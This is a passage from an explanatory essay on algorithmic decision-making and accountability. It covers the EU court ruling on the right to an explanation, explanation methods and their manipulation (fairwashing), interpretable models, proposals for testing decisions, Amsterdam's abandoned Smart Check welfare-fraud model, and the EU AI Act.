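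The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", briefly and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the result it sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal.

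Scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, since the word "explanation" appears only in its introductory notes. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, both better known in this dispute as critics of technical fixes, argued in 2017 that it did. The Court agreed that the GDPR contained "a genuine right to an explanation" and said the right's main purpose was to let people contest the decision.

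The right covers only decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court's 2023 ruling on the German agency SCHUFA mostly prevents credit agencies from avoiding the right by arguing that they only calculate a number and the phone company decides. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A lender whose staff really weigh the score against other evidence still falls outside the rule, much as some employers fall outside New York's rule.

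Dun & Bradstreet's trade secrets did not automatically entitle it to withhold an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal secrets, or other people's data, must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that member states may not decide the question in advance. A judge can therefore check a company's account against its records, though CK herself might never see that evidence.

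### Changes to the law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would, among other changes to the GDPR, make it easier for companies to leave decisions to software. Companies may do so now if it is necessary for a contract, and the Commission wanted to make that necessity easier to establish. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned that the Commission's version could make automated decisions the default in credit and employment, and welcomed national governments' removal of the change from their first compromise text. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the governments, restored the change in its June draft, stating that a company may leave a decision to software even if a person could have made it. People would still be able to ask for an explanation of automated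 decisions.

The other change threatens claims like CK's more, because it concerns the right of access to personal data, which is the basis of the judgment. The June draft would let a company refuse a request if it could demonstrate that the person had an abusive intention. One of its examples is a request made to harm a court case. A company facing a lawsuit could try to describe an honest search for evidence that way.

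None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament expects to settle its own in February. The two sides must then negotiate a common text, and the 2025 judgment applies in full until they adopt one.

### One refusal explained in three ways

The Court left companies to choose a method of explanation. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a bank uses the scorecard below and lends to anyone with at least 30 points.

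| | Points | Applicant's data | Applicant's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2 per €100 | €2,200 | 44 |
| Monthly debt repayments | −2 per €100 | €400 | −8 |
| Missed payments in the past year | −10 each | 1 | −10 |
| Total | | | 26 |

The applicant is four points short, and the bank refuses the loan. The bank could explain the refusal by handing over the table, because the model is simple enough to read. The applicant could then check the data and the arithmetic, and see that nothing else counted. If the missed payment is a mistake in the records, the correct total is 36 and the bank should have approved the loan.

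Many newer models combine hundreds of decision trees, so nobody can read them directly. Researchers have developed methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a result. LIME, published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data and runs the model on each one. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies most like the applicant most heavily, and presents the formula's weights as the explanation.

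SHAP, published a year later, divides up the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. It gives the model the applicant's data one item at a time, notes how much each item changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order. On a scorecard that only adds up points, the order makes no difference, and each input's contribution is:

points per unit × (applicant's value − average value)

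Say the average applicant earns €2,500, repays €300 and has missed 0.2 payments, which gives an average score of 42.

| | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Income | 2 × (22 − 25) = −6 |
| Debt repayments | −2 × (4 − 3) = −2 |
| Missed payments | −10 × (1 − 0.2) = −8 |

The contributions add up to −16, which lowers the score from 42 to 26. By this explanation, the missed payment lowered it the most.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with €200 more income a month, you would have been accepted". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this form of explanation for the GDPR in 2017, partly because a company can provide it without revealing its model. This form is the closest of the three to what the Court suggested.

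All three explanations are true, but the counterfactual highlights income, while SHAP highlights the missed payment. The bank could also have told the applicant to cut repayments by €200. If it also deducted points for living in certain postcodes, it could still give the same true explanation about income without mentioning the postcode. SHAP's figures also depend on whom somebody chooses to compare the applicant with. If the comparison group earns €2,200 on average, the applicant's income contributes nothing to the refusal, although the model and the decision are the same.

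### Explanations that mislead

A company that wanted to hide discrimination could go much further than choosing a convenient counterfactual. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues demonstrated one way in *Fairwashing* (2019), which defines the term as giving the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They trained opaque models on public data, including ProPublica's records from Broward County. They then used a program to search for short lists of rules that mostly matched a model's answers but treated groups more equally. A company could publish such a list as a summary of its model. The list differs from the model for only a minority of people, but those cases would have revealed much of the bias.

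LIME and SHAP have a different weakness, because both test a model on artificial people, whose data often combine in unrealistic ways. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues trained a program to tell these artificial people from real ones, and used it to build a model that treats the two differently. In a test on German loan records, the model based its decisions on sex for real applicants and on the size of repayments relative to income for artificial ones. LIME usually attributed the decisions to repayments. The technique worked less well against SHAP, which still often understated the importance of sex.

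Readers don't necessarily notice when an explanation conceals a model's use of race or gender. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020) showed people who knew about bail decisions different explanations of a model that relied on both. One kind of explanation closely reproduced the model's decisions but used other facts that were correlated with race and gender. Participants were far more willing to trust the model after seeing this explanation than after seeing one that mentioned race and gender. This is legitimation on a small scale, since the explanation increased trust in the model without making it less biased.

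Later research has extended both the attacks and the defences. In 2023 Gabriel Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues made a sensitive trait look less important in SHAP's explanations by carefully selecting the people used for comparison, and an auditor would have had trouble detecting the selection. Chhavi Yadav and colleagues' *ExpProof* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that don't reveal the secret behind it. A lender could use one to prove that a LIME explanation came from the model it had registered, while keeping the model private. This would catch a company that made up its explanation. It would not catch Slack's model, which is designed to make LIME's explanations misleading, because the proof only shows that the explanation came from the registered model.

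All of this shows what a dishonest company could do, but nobody knows how many lenders do it. CK's case suggests that the ordinary problem is cruder. The Vienna court found clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet had given her false information. The company didn't need any special technique to do so.

### Models that need no explanation

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected on technical grounds to explaining opaque models. She argued that an explanation of such a model can never be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be as good as the model and nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people have no way of knowing it. Rudin wanted lenders and courts to start with models that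 people can read.

Rudin argued that the difference in accuracy between readable and opaque models, the usual objection to readable ones, is generally small for data that fits in a table, such as income, debts or past convictions. Her best-known example, a model for defendants in Broward County, predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which has more than 130 questions. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition for explanations of opaque models. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that predicted about as well as the best opaque ones.

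This is a strong argument against the scores that need LIME or SHAP, and following it would make most of the fairwashing tricks pointless. It is less useful to someone who objects to the score itself. The Broward County rules visibly count being a young man as a reason to expect an arrest, but that visibility does not make it fair to jail a young man on that basis. Amsterdam's officials later built a readable model to look for welfare fraud, and it was still biased.

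Rudin acknowledged that companies also have reasons to prefer secrecy. An agency that sells credit scores would find it hard to charge for a short table that its customers could copy. She therefore suggested a rule that nobody may use an opaque model for certain important decisions if a readable one performs equally well. The Court of Justice set a much weaker requirement, under which a lender may use any model provided it can explain the results.

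### What a person can do with an explanation

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale anticipated CK's difficulties in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), published before the GDPR took effect. They argued that a right to an explanation was probably not the remedy people were looking for, because it relies on individuals to find out that software judged them, request the information, understand it and then challenge the company. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise. Edwards and Veale called the belief that people would manage all this the "transparency fallacy", and compared it to the idea that people meaningfully consent to the privacy policies they click through. They put more hope in duties on companies that apply before anyone complains, such as assessing a system's risks before using it, and in organisations that can act for many people at once.

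CK had won by October 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice explained what she was entitled to and sent the case back to Vienna. Companies know that very few people would pursue a €10 phone contract that far.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a broader objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argued that disclosure changes nothing unless people who see a problem can make somebody fix it, and that people who keep learning about abuses they can't stop may become cynical. They also thought that looking inside an algorithm was the wrong approach, because its effects depend on the companies, customers and rules around it. The data that the Vienna court's expert mentioned included addresses. An honest explanation might have told CK that her address counted against her, but it would not have stopped phone companies from buying scores that depend on where people live.

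Reformers can reply that people do use this information. The contradiction in Dun & Bradstreet's account came to light only because CK had a right to ask for an explanation. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), which reports a trade union institute's study of the Digital Omnibus, gives the example of Uber drivers who used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights at work. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to explain automated decisions about some of its drivers, including decisions to deactivate their accounts. A union had supported the drivers, roughly the kind of collective help that Edwards and Veale recommended.

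CK's persistence also helped other people, because courts in all 27 EU member states must now follow the judgment she obtained. But the judgment helps only people who ask for an explanation, and companies still decide whether to score phone customers.

### A right to test the decision

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that researchers and legislators have confused understanding a decision with being able to challenge it. An applicant who reads that her debts are too high for her income knows the reason for the decision, but she cannot check the bank's calculation, see how it treated similar people or find out whether correcting an old debt would have changed the decision. Stewart wants to give people "evidentiary rights" to do these things, mainly by letting them question the system themselves.

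Within 30 days of a refusal, a person could request access to a copy of the exact version of the model that scored them. They could change their data up to 50 times and see how each change affected the score, without seeing the model itself. In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would have to justify the difference to whoever hears her appeal, but would not have to hire her.

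An ordinary counterfactual explanation also describes a change that would have altered the result, but the company chooses which change to mention. Under Stewart's proposal, the refused borrower could type in a different postcode and discover what the bank had left out. Stewart thinks European authorities could interpret the GDPR's existing wording on meaningful information to include this right. The 2025 judgment gives borrowers less than this, allowing the company to describe how different data would have changed the result and leaving the checking to a court or regulator.

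Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes over algorithms between 2012 and 2025, in fields from credit to criminal justice. Claimants who obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of their 109 concluded cases. Those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. The quality of the company's explanation seemed to make no difference. Claimants with evidence succeeded in 34 of 36 cases in which they had received a detailed explanation and 33 of 35 in which they had received none. All four claimants who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

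The comparison is much weaker than it looks from the percentages. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, claimants with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence, and Stewart, who did all the coding, says the figures cannot show cause and effect. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted claimants as having partial access to evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that already have a better case. The group without evidence is tiny, and its one success came from California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry. Structural critics could fairly point out that political pressure worked there when individual challenges could not.

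Evidence does not help a claimant if the law does not support the claim. In six of the cases, people who sued internet platforms had full access to evidence about the algorithms but lost, because American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Similarly, a borrower might prove that a lender refused her a loan because of her postcode, and find that no law forbids this.

Companies could also cheat by using software that detects a test, makes fair decisions during it and discriminates again afterwards, as Slack's model did with artificial applicants. Stewart compares this to carmakers' emissions fraud and proposes unannounced tests by regulators, records of whether the software handles test queries differently, and penalties if it does. These are audits, so an individual's right to test a decision would depend on a regulator also testing companies.

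The proposal eases Edwards and Veale's worry about the burden on individuals but doesn't remove it, because a borrower still has to suspect that the bank is using their postcode in order to catch it. Stewart wants a standard set of changes to be tested automatically on request, with the results given in plain language, and funding for public testing services to help with harder cases. The model is housing testing in the United States, where trained testers pose as tenants to detect discrimination. Most testers work for civil rights organisations, and renters seldom do the testing themselves.

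## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare-fraud model

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Slimme Check (Smart Check), software to pick out applications for social assistance, the Dutch minimum-income benefit, that needed a closer look. Officials chose a model that people can interpret, tested it for bias and corrected the bias they found. They also consulted outside experts and welfare recipients. Then they tried the model on real applications. The project is the closest thing to a test of whether following recommended practice is enough.

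Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. Over six years the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of risk profiles from an algorithm. Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants. Some fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Rotterdam used software to score its welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that this model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Rotterdam officials said they had never tested whether it flagged vulnerable groups too often, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam's own earlier "Fraud Scorecard" had counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

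In the ordinary process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, said in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, which was equal treatment but intruded on everyone.

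Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of people investigated and increase the share of investigations that found problems. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city cared less about catching fraudsters than about keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much benefit has to repay the excess. Officials projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collectors.

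### How the model chose applications

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes and other facts that might stand in for ethnicity.

The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which works like a credit scorecard in which each fact adds or subtracts points. The main difference is that the software learns a separate curve for each input, so a second address, for example, could raise the score a lot and a third hardly at all. Officials could see from the curves what had raised a person's score. Cynthia Rudin had recommended this kind of model for decisions with serious consequences.

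An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, an employee there first checked whether the application deserved investigation. A second employee carried out any investigation, and a third, in another department, decided on the benefit.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems that no choice of inputs could remove. The records covered only people already selected for investigation. More than half of the records carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in ordinary practice. The label was also subjective, and the city admitted that its staff could interpret it differently. Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher at the University of Amsterdam whose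 laboratory the city consulted, warned that a model trained on past cases would inherit past biases. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one ethnic group more than others, the model could learn to wrongly flag that group more often too.

### Who was wronged by the first model

City analysts ran the first version of Smart Check in May 2022. That month, the City of Amsterdam also published *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), which says that biases often arise because a model uses sensitive information such as age or gender. Smart Check was biased even though it used neither age nor gender.

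European privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so journalists could not check the model in the usual way. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the solution. The journalists wrote the tests, officials ran them on the real data, and the city sent back totals for each group. These are the results for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
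|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who should not be (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to people without Dutch nationality, but the last row suggests that it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistaken. ProPublica and Northpointe had argued over the same two kinds of figure in Broward County, and the conflict here also comes from a difference in base rates. The percentages imply that caseworkers thought about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in these records deserved investigation, compared with about 60 per cent of the others.

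The city decided to equalise the second row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Officials reasoned that the harm was being investigated needlessly, so each group should face it at the same rate. They rejected the last row because they thought it measured the model's efficiency and showed little about its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

This is a defensible choice, but it still leaves some people worse off, and both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants could have reason to complain. Suppose the city met its definition of fairness by reducing the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70 per cent, and everything else stayed the same. The model would then wrongly flag 137 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants instead of 177. But only about 403 of the 1,000 had nothing to investigate, and 34 per cent of them would still be flagged, compared with 26 per cent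 of such Dutch applicants. Of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, 28 per cent would be wrong, compared with 40 per cent of those on Dutch applicants, a wider gap than before.

When base rates differ, no imperfect model can make all these measures equal, but a change can improve several of them together. In the example above, the gap in the first row shrinks too, from about 18 percentage points to 14. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the trade-off by comparing it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another.

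The city also took the unusual step of testing its caseworkers, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality, while caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. So the model had not simply copied the caseworkers' habits, as Ghebreab's warning might suggest. The model's bias could have come from the way investigators judged the cases they received, from real differences in how often people made mistakes on the forms, or from both. The city did not know which, and went ahead with a correction that did not depend on the cause.

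### Reweighting the training data

The largest gap was between nationalities that the city classed as Western and non-Western. The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality. The team knew the project would end if it could not fix this, and chose reweighting, which makes some training records count more than others.

In the standard version, which the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described in 2012, the developer first counts the records in each combination of group and label. The next step is to work out how many records each combination would have if the label had nothing to do with the group. The weight is the second number divided by the first:

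weight = (records in the group × records with the label) / (all records × records with both)

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 past investigations were of people with a Western nationality, 400 were of people with a non-Western one, and half of the 1,000 cases were investigation-worthy.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |
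| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 260 | 0.77 | 200 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 140 | 1.43 | 200 |

In the original records, 40 per cent of the Western group and 65 per cent of the non-Western group are investigation-worthy. After weighting, both shares are 50 per cent. The developers then train the model as usual, except that a mistake on a record with a weight of 1.43 counts 1.43 times as much. Wrongly suspecting someone with a non-Western nationality therefore counts more than before, and missing a problem in that group counts less. An input such as the number of addresses can no longer raise the score merely because migrants tend to have more of them. The developers use nationality only to set the weights, so the model never receives it as an input.

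After Amsterdam changed its weights in these directions, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the Western and non-Western groups in the test data. In internal tests it was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved attention. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model was still biased against men, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for, grew.

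Officials now felt confident in the model, which Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved. In the Algorithm Register, the city told the public that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could judge applications better than a member of staff.

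### What happened in the pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023. The April start date appears in the register and in *Slimme Check* (2024), an account that the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, published after the project ended. The journalists' analysis gives June as the start, and the city had originally planned to begin in March.

The city put nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The number of investigations went up, although the model was mainly meant to reduce it. Flagged applications were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those caseworkers chose. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

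Investigations rose because the model was trained on records in which half the cases were investigation-worthy, and its scores reflected that rate. If only 7 per cent of ordinary applications deserve investigation, and they otherwise resemble the training records, a score at the threshold of 0.56 corresponds to a probability of about 9 per cent. The threshold was far too low, and the city could have raised it.

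The reversal is harder to explain and may be partly due to chance. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 men and 800 women, a model that wrongly flagged 67 men and 82 women would have a 22 per cent higher rate of wrongful flags for women. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the model treated both sexes the same, so a pilot of 1,600 applications can establish little about differences of this size. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran the tests for the journalists.

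Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of the model's performance is more convincing, because they published the totals they received from the city and the platform's page gives no figures. But "inconclusive" may be the better word for the bias results, since Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. A comparison with caseworkers over the same months might have helped, but the city could not make one because the model had replaced their first screening.

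### Whether to give it another year

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with "enormous bias". Council members accepted the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

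Benefit recipients, whom Smart Check was supposed to help, had told the city to stop 20 months earlier through the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 recipients and advocates. The council first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights "and should be discontinued". It thought running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 50 of the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent.

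The council had also objected that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. The developers removed age and some other inputs, then continued with the project. Openresearch.amsterdam counts this as a success for citizen participation, which it says "played a crucial role" in development. The council asked the city to end the project. The city instead used the council's advice to improve the model and the council's objections as evidence of consultation, which is a small but clear example of legitimation.

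Hans de Zwart, a former director of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, made the broadest case against Smart Check. He had advised the city on its algorithms for almost two years before he saw this one. In a letter to officials, he argued that reweighting might remove bias against migrants as a whole while leaving it in place for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. Such biases would be hard to find because six yes-or-no traits produce 64 combinations, and the pilot had an average of only 25 applications for each. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, because the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk.

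De Zwart also objected to using past data to judge people's future behaviour. That objection applies more to bail scores than to Smart Check, which estimated whether an application already contained an error. His more awkward question for the city was why it didn't build an algorithm to look for people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. The technology would be similar, and a false positive would lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

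De Koning said the staff would have liked about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Critics found it difficult to answer the staff's argument that ending the pilot sent every application back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. "It is a decision to go back to the analog process," said Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model. De Zwart's point about hidden combinations of traits also applies to caseworkers, whose bias can't be corrected by reweighting as a model's can. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

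Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always called the caseworkers' existing process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork and officials' distrust of applicants. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the money might have paid for more staff to contact people in person. She also complained that, after years of work, the city had told councillors about the pilot only in the month it was due to start and had not asked them to vote on it.

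If Smart Check had continued for another year, a higher threshold would probably have reduced the number of investigations, and more data would have shown whether the bias was real. But the Participation Council objected to profiling every applicant to find a few cases of fraud, and neither change would have addressed that. Ending the project did not resolve this objection either. Groot Wassink ended Smart Check because he could not rule out discrimination, so a later alderman with a better test result could start it again. Bodaar, at least, had lost interest by 2025. "Niente, zero, nada," he said about using AI to assess applicants. "We're not going to do that anymore."

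### Correcting a bias without knowing its cause

*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights by Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, helps to explain why a correction like Amsterdam's can fail. Weerts concludes that adjusting a model to meet a numerical target does not effectively prevent discrimination unless someone first finds the cause of the difference between groups.

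A gap in error rates can have several causes, and each needs a different response. If the model predicts poorly for one group because it has little data on that group, the developer should collect more data or find better inputs. If the label is wrong, as in the American hospital score, the developer needs a better one. If the difference reflects real inequality, the remedy may lie outside the model. Weerts gives the example of people who make more mistakes because Dutch is not their first language. A model that learns to predict those mistakes and labels them as fraud will select these people more often, while clearer information might prevent the mistakes. Reweighting removes the link between group and label from the training data, regardless of whether the link came from prejudice, confusing forms or actual fraud.

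As with the hospital score, leaving out sensitive inputs was not enough. An accurate model reproduces any link between the label and a protected trait, even after its developers remove the obvious proxies.

The error rates may be unreliable. A city that has only checked suspicious applications does not know how many of the others contained problems, so it cannot properly calculate how many people were wrongly flagged or wrongly ignored. Weerts's preferred remedy is to check a random sample. The 14 data professionals she interviewed, who work for Dutch public and semi-public bodies, saw practical difficulties, because inspectors dislike checking people who are almost certainly in order and the sample has to be huge where problems are rare. If 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent, finding 300 of them requires a random sample of about 10,000. Even so, more Dutch organisations have begun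 to check random samples.

None of the 14 interviewees used the standard debiasing methods from the research literature, and several said they did not support them. Computer scientists have published hundreds of these methods in a decade. The sample is too small to represent the whole public sector, but the finding suggests that much of the field's technical work has gone into tools that officials like them do not want. This supports the critics' complaint about misdirected effort, although Weerts's own remedies are also mostly technical.

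She also shows that the law ties fairness to performance more closely than Amsterdam's tests did. Under Dutch and European law, a rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim, helps to achieve that aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Being selected for a check counts as a disadvantage even if it has no further consequences. A model that selects one group more often without finding more problems than the old method therefore fails the requirement to help achieve its aim, whatever its developers have done about bias. If the journalists' figures are right, the pilot gave the city a legal reason to stop as well as a political one.

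The Dutch interviews also show that some organisations decide not to test for discrimination because they fear damage to their reputation. Amsterdam tested its model, disclosed the code and helped journalists to publish the failure, while Rotterdam could say for years that it knew of no bias because it had never looked for any. An official who compares the publicity might conclude that it is safer not to test. Testing the caseworkers created the same disincentive, because Amsterdam now has a documented bias for which it has no remedy.

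In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview for her university's magazine, Cursor, Weerts said she agreed to some extent with Amnesty International, which thinks the Dutch government should perhaps stop using such algorithms altogether. But she called herself "still an engineer at heart" and thought a working system should be possible in some cases. She doubted it would be worth the money once a city had paid for the experts and the upkeep, and suggested it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

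### The case against prediction in general

Other researchers think failures like Amsterdam's are built into this type of system. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues examine software that uses machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and makes decisions about them based on those predictions. Solon Barocas, an organiser of the 2014 workshop in Montreal, is a co-author. The team reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important systems and found the same seven shortcomings in all of them. They argue that redesign cannot easily remove these shortcomings, and that developers should have to show such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

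Smart Check falls at the edge of their definition, since it looked for existing errors and a person made the final decision. But several of the shortcomings fit it well. The people in the training data differed from those the city used the model on, the label was a poor measure of what the city cared about, and adjusting the algorithm did not remove the differences between groups. Another shortcoming is that developers promise savings, but people need a way to contest decisions, and a proper appeals process uses up much of the money saved. Amsterdam's three layers of human checking raise a similar doubt about the €2.4 million.

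Their rule on the burden of proof resembles the one Groot Wassink applied when he stopped a model he could not show to be free of discrimination. But nobody applies the rule to the alternative, which is selection by staff. Weerts cites an audit of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, which looked for students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. Staff had selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students. If cities have to prove that software is harmless but can leave the choice to staff without any evidence, they may keep the more discriminatory method. The rule makes more sense where a city could avoid selecting people at all, for instance by simplifying the application so that there are fewer errors to look for.

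Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses of Delft University of Technology raised a different objection in *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), a report published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. They criticised European policymakers for relying on debiasing as the answer to discrimination by AI. They argued that this turns a social and political problem into a matter of software design, and so leaves it to the companies that design the software. They wanted legislators to consider how AI changes the organisations that adopt it and makes them dependent on a few large technology firms.

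The part of the argument about companies fits Amsterdam poorly, because the city built Smart Check itself, disclosed how it worked and abandoned it without having to break a contract. The rest of the argument fits better. IJmker said that politics came in with questions such as what counts as justified profiling, which "you cannot put into a checkbox". Council members first discussed these questions at length in early 2024, after the alderman had ended the pilot.

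### What the EU AI Act would have required

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, combines the two approaches by banning some uses of AI and allowing others on conditions. The bans, which have applied since February 2025, include predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. They also include social scoring, in which people suffer because of behaviour in an unrelated part of their lives or out of proportion to what they did. Under the European Commission's guidelines, for example, a welfare agency may not estimate the risk of benefit fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as the nationality of a person's spouse. This ban would probably not have covered Smart Check, because its inputs, such as assets and earlier benefits, were relevant enough.

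The Act would instead have treated it as "high-risk", like other systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits. Amsterdam might have claimed the exception for software that does only preparatory work, because its staff made the decisions, but that exception does not apply to systems that profile individuals. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Public bodies that use them must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system.

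Amsterdam had done most of this voluntarily. It had carried out a human rights assessment, tested for bias, kept a person involved at every later step and registered the model, and it still produced a system that it could not defend. The Act's conditions would be more useful in a city like Rotterdam, where nobody had tested the model. The Act would also ease one of the difficulties Weerts describes. Privacy law mostly forbids organisations to use data on ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, even to check for discrimination, but the Act makes an exception for testing high-risk systems, under strict safeguards.

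The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, under the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 into line. For now, a European city that wants to score welfare applicants has to follow privacy and equal-treatment law, but it does not have to run the tests that led Amsterdam to stop.

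## Racial bias in British police face searches

Amsterdam gave up its welfare model because officials could not rule out discrimination. British police chiefs learned in September 2024 that their software for searching custody photographs was biased. They could greatly reduce the bias by changing one setting, and they did, but they changed it back a month later because forces were getting fewer leads.

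Police use the software after an event to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software, forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month on some 19 million photographs in the shared Police National Database.

Live facial recognition is a separate system. Cameras, often on a van, scan everyone who walks past and alert officers to anyone who resembles a person on a watchlist. Every force in England and Wales searches custody photographs, but only 13 of the 43 used live cameras in March 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The live cameras run on a different company's software, so a test of one system cannot show how well the other performs.

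### How the laboratory tested custody searches

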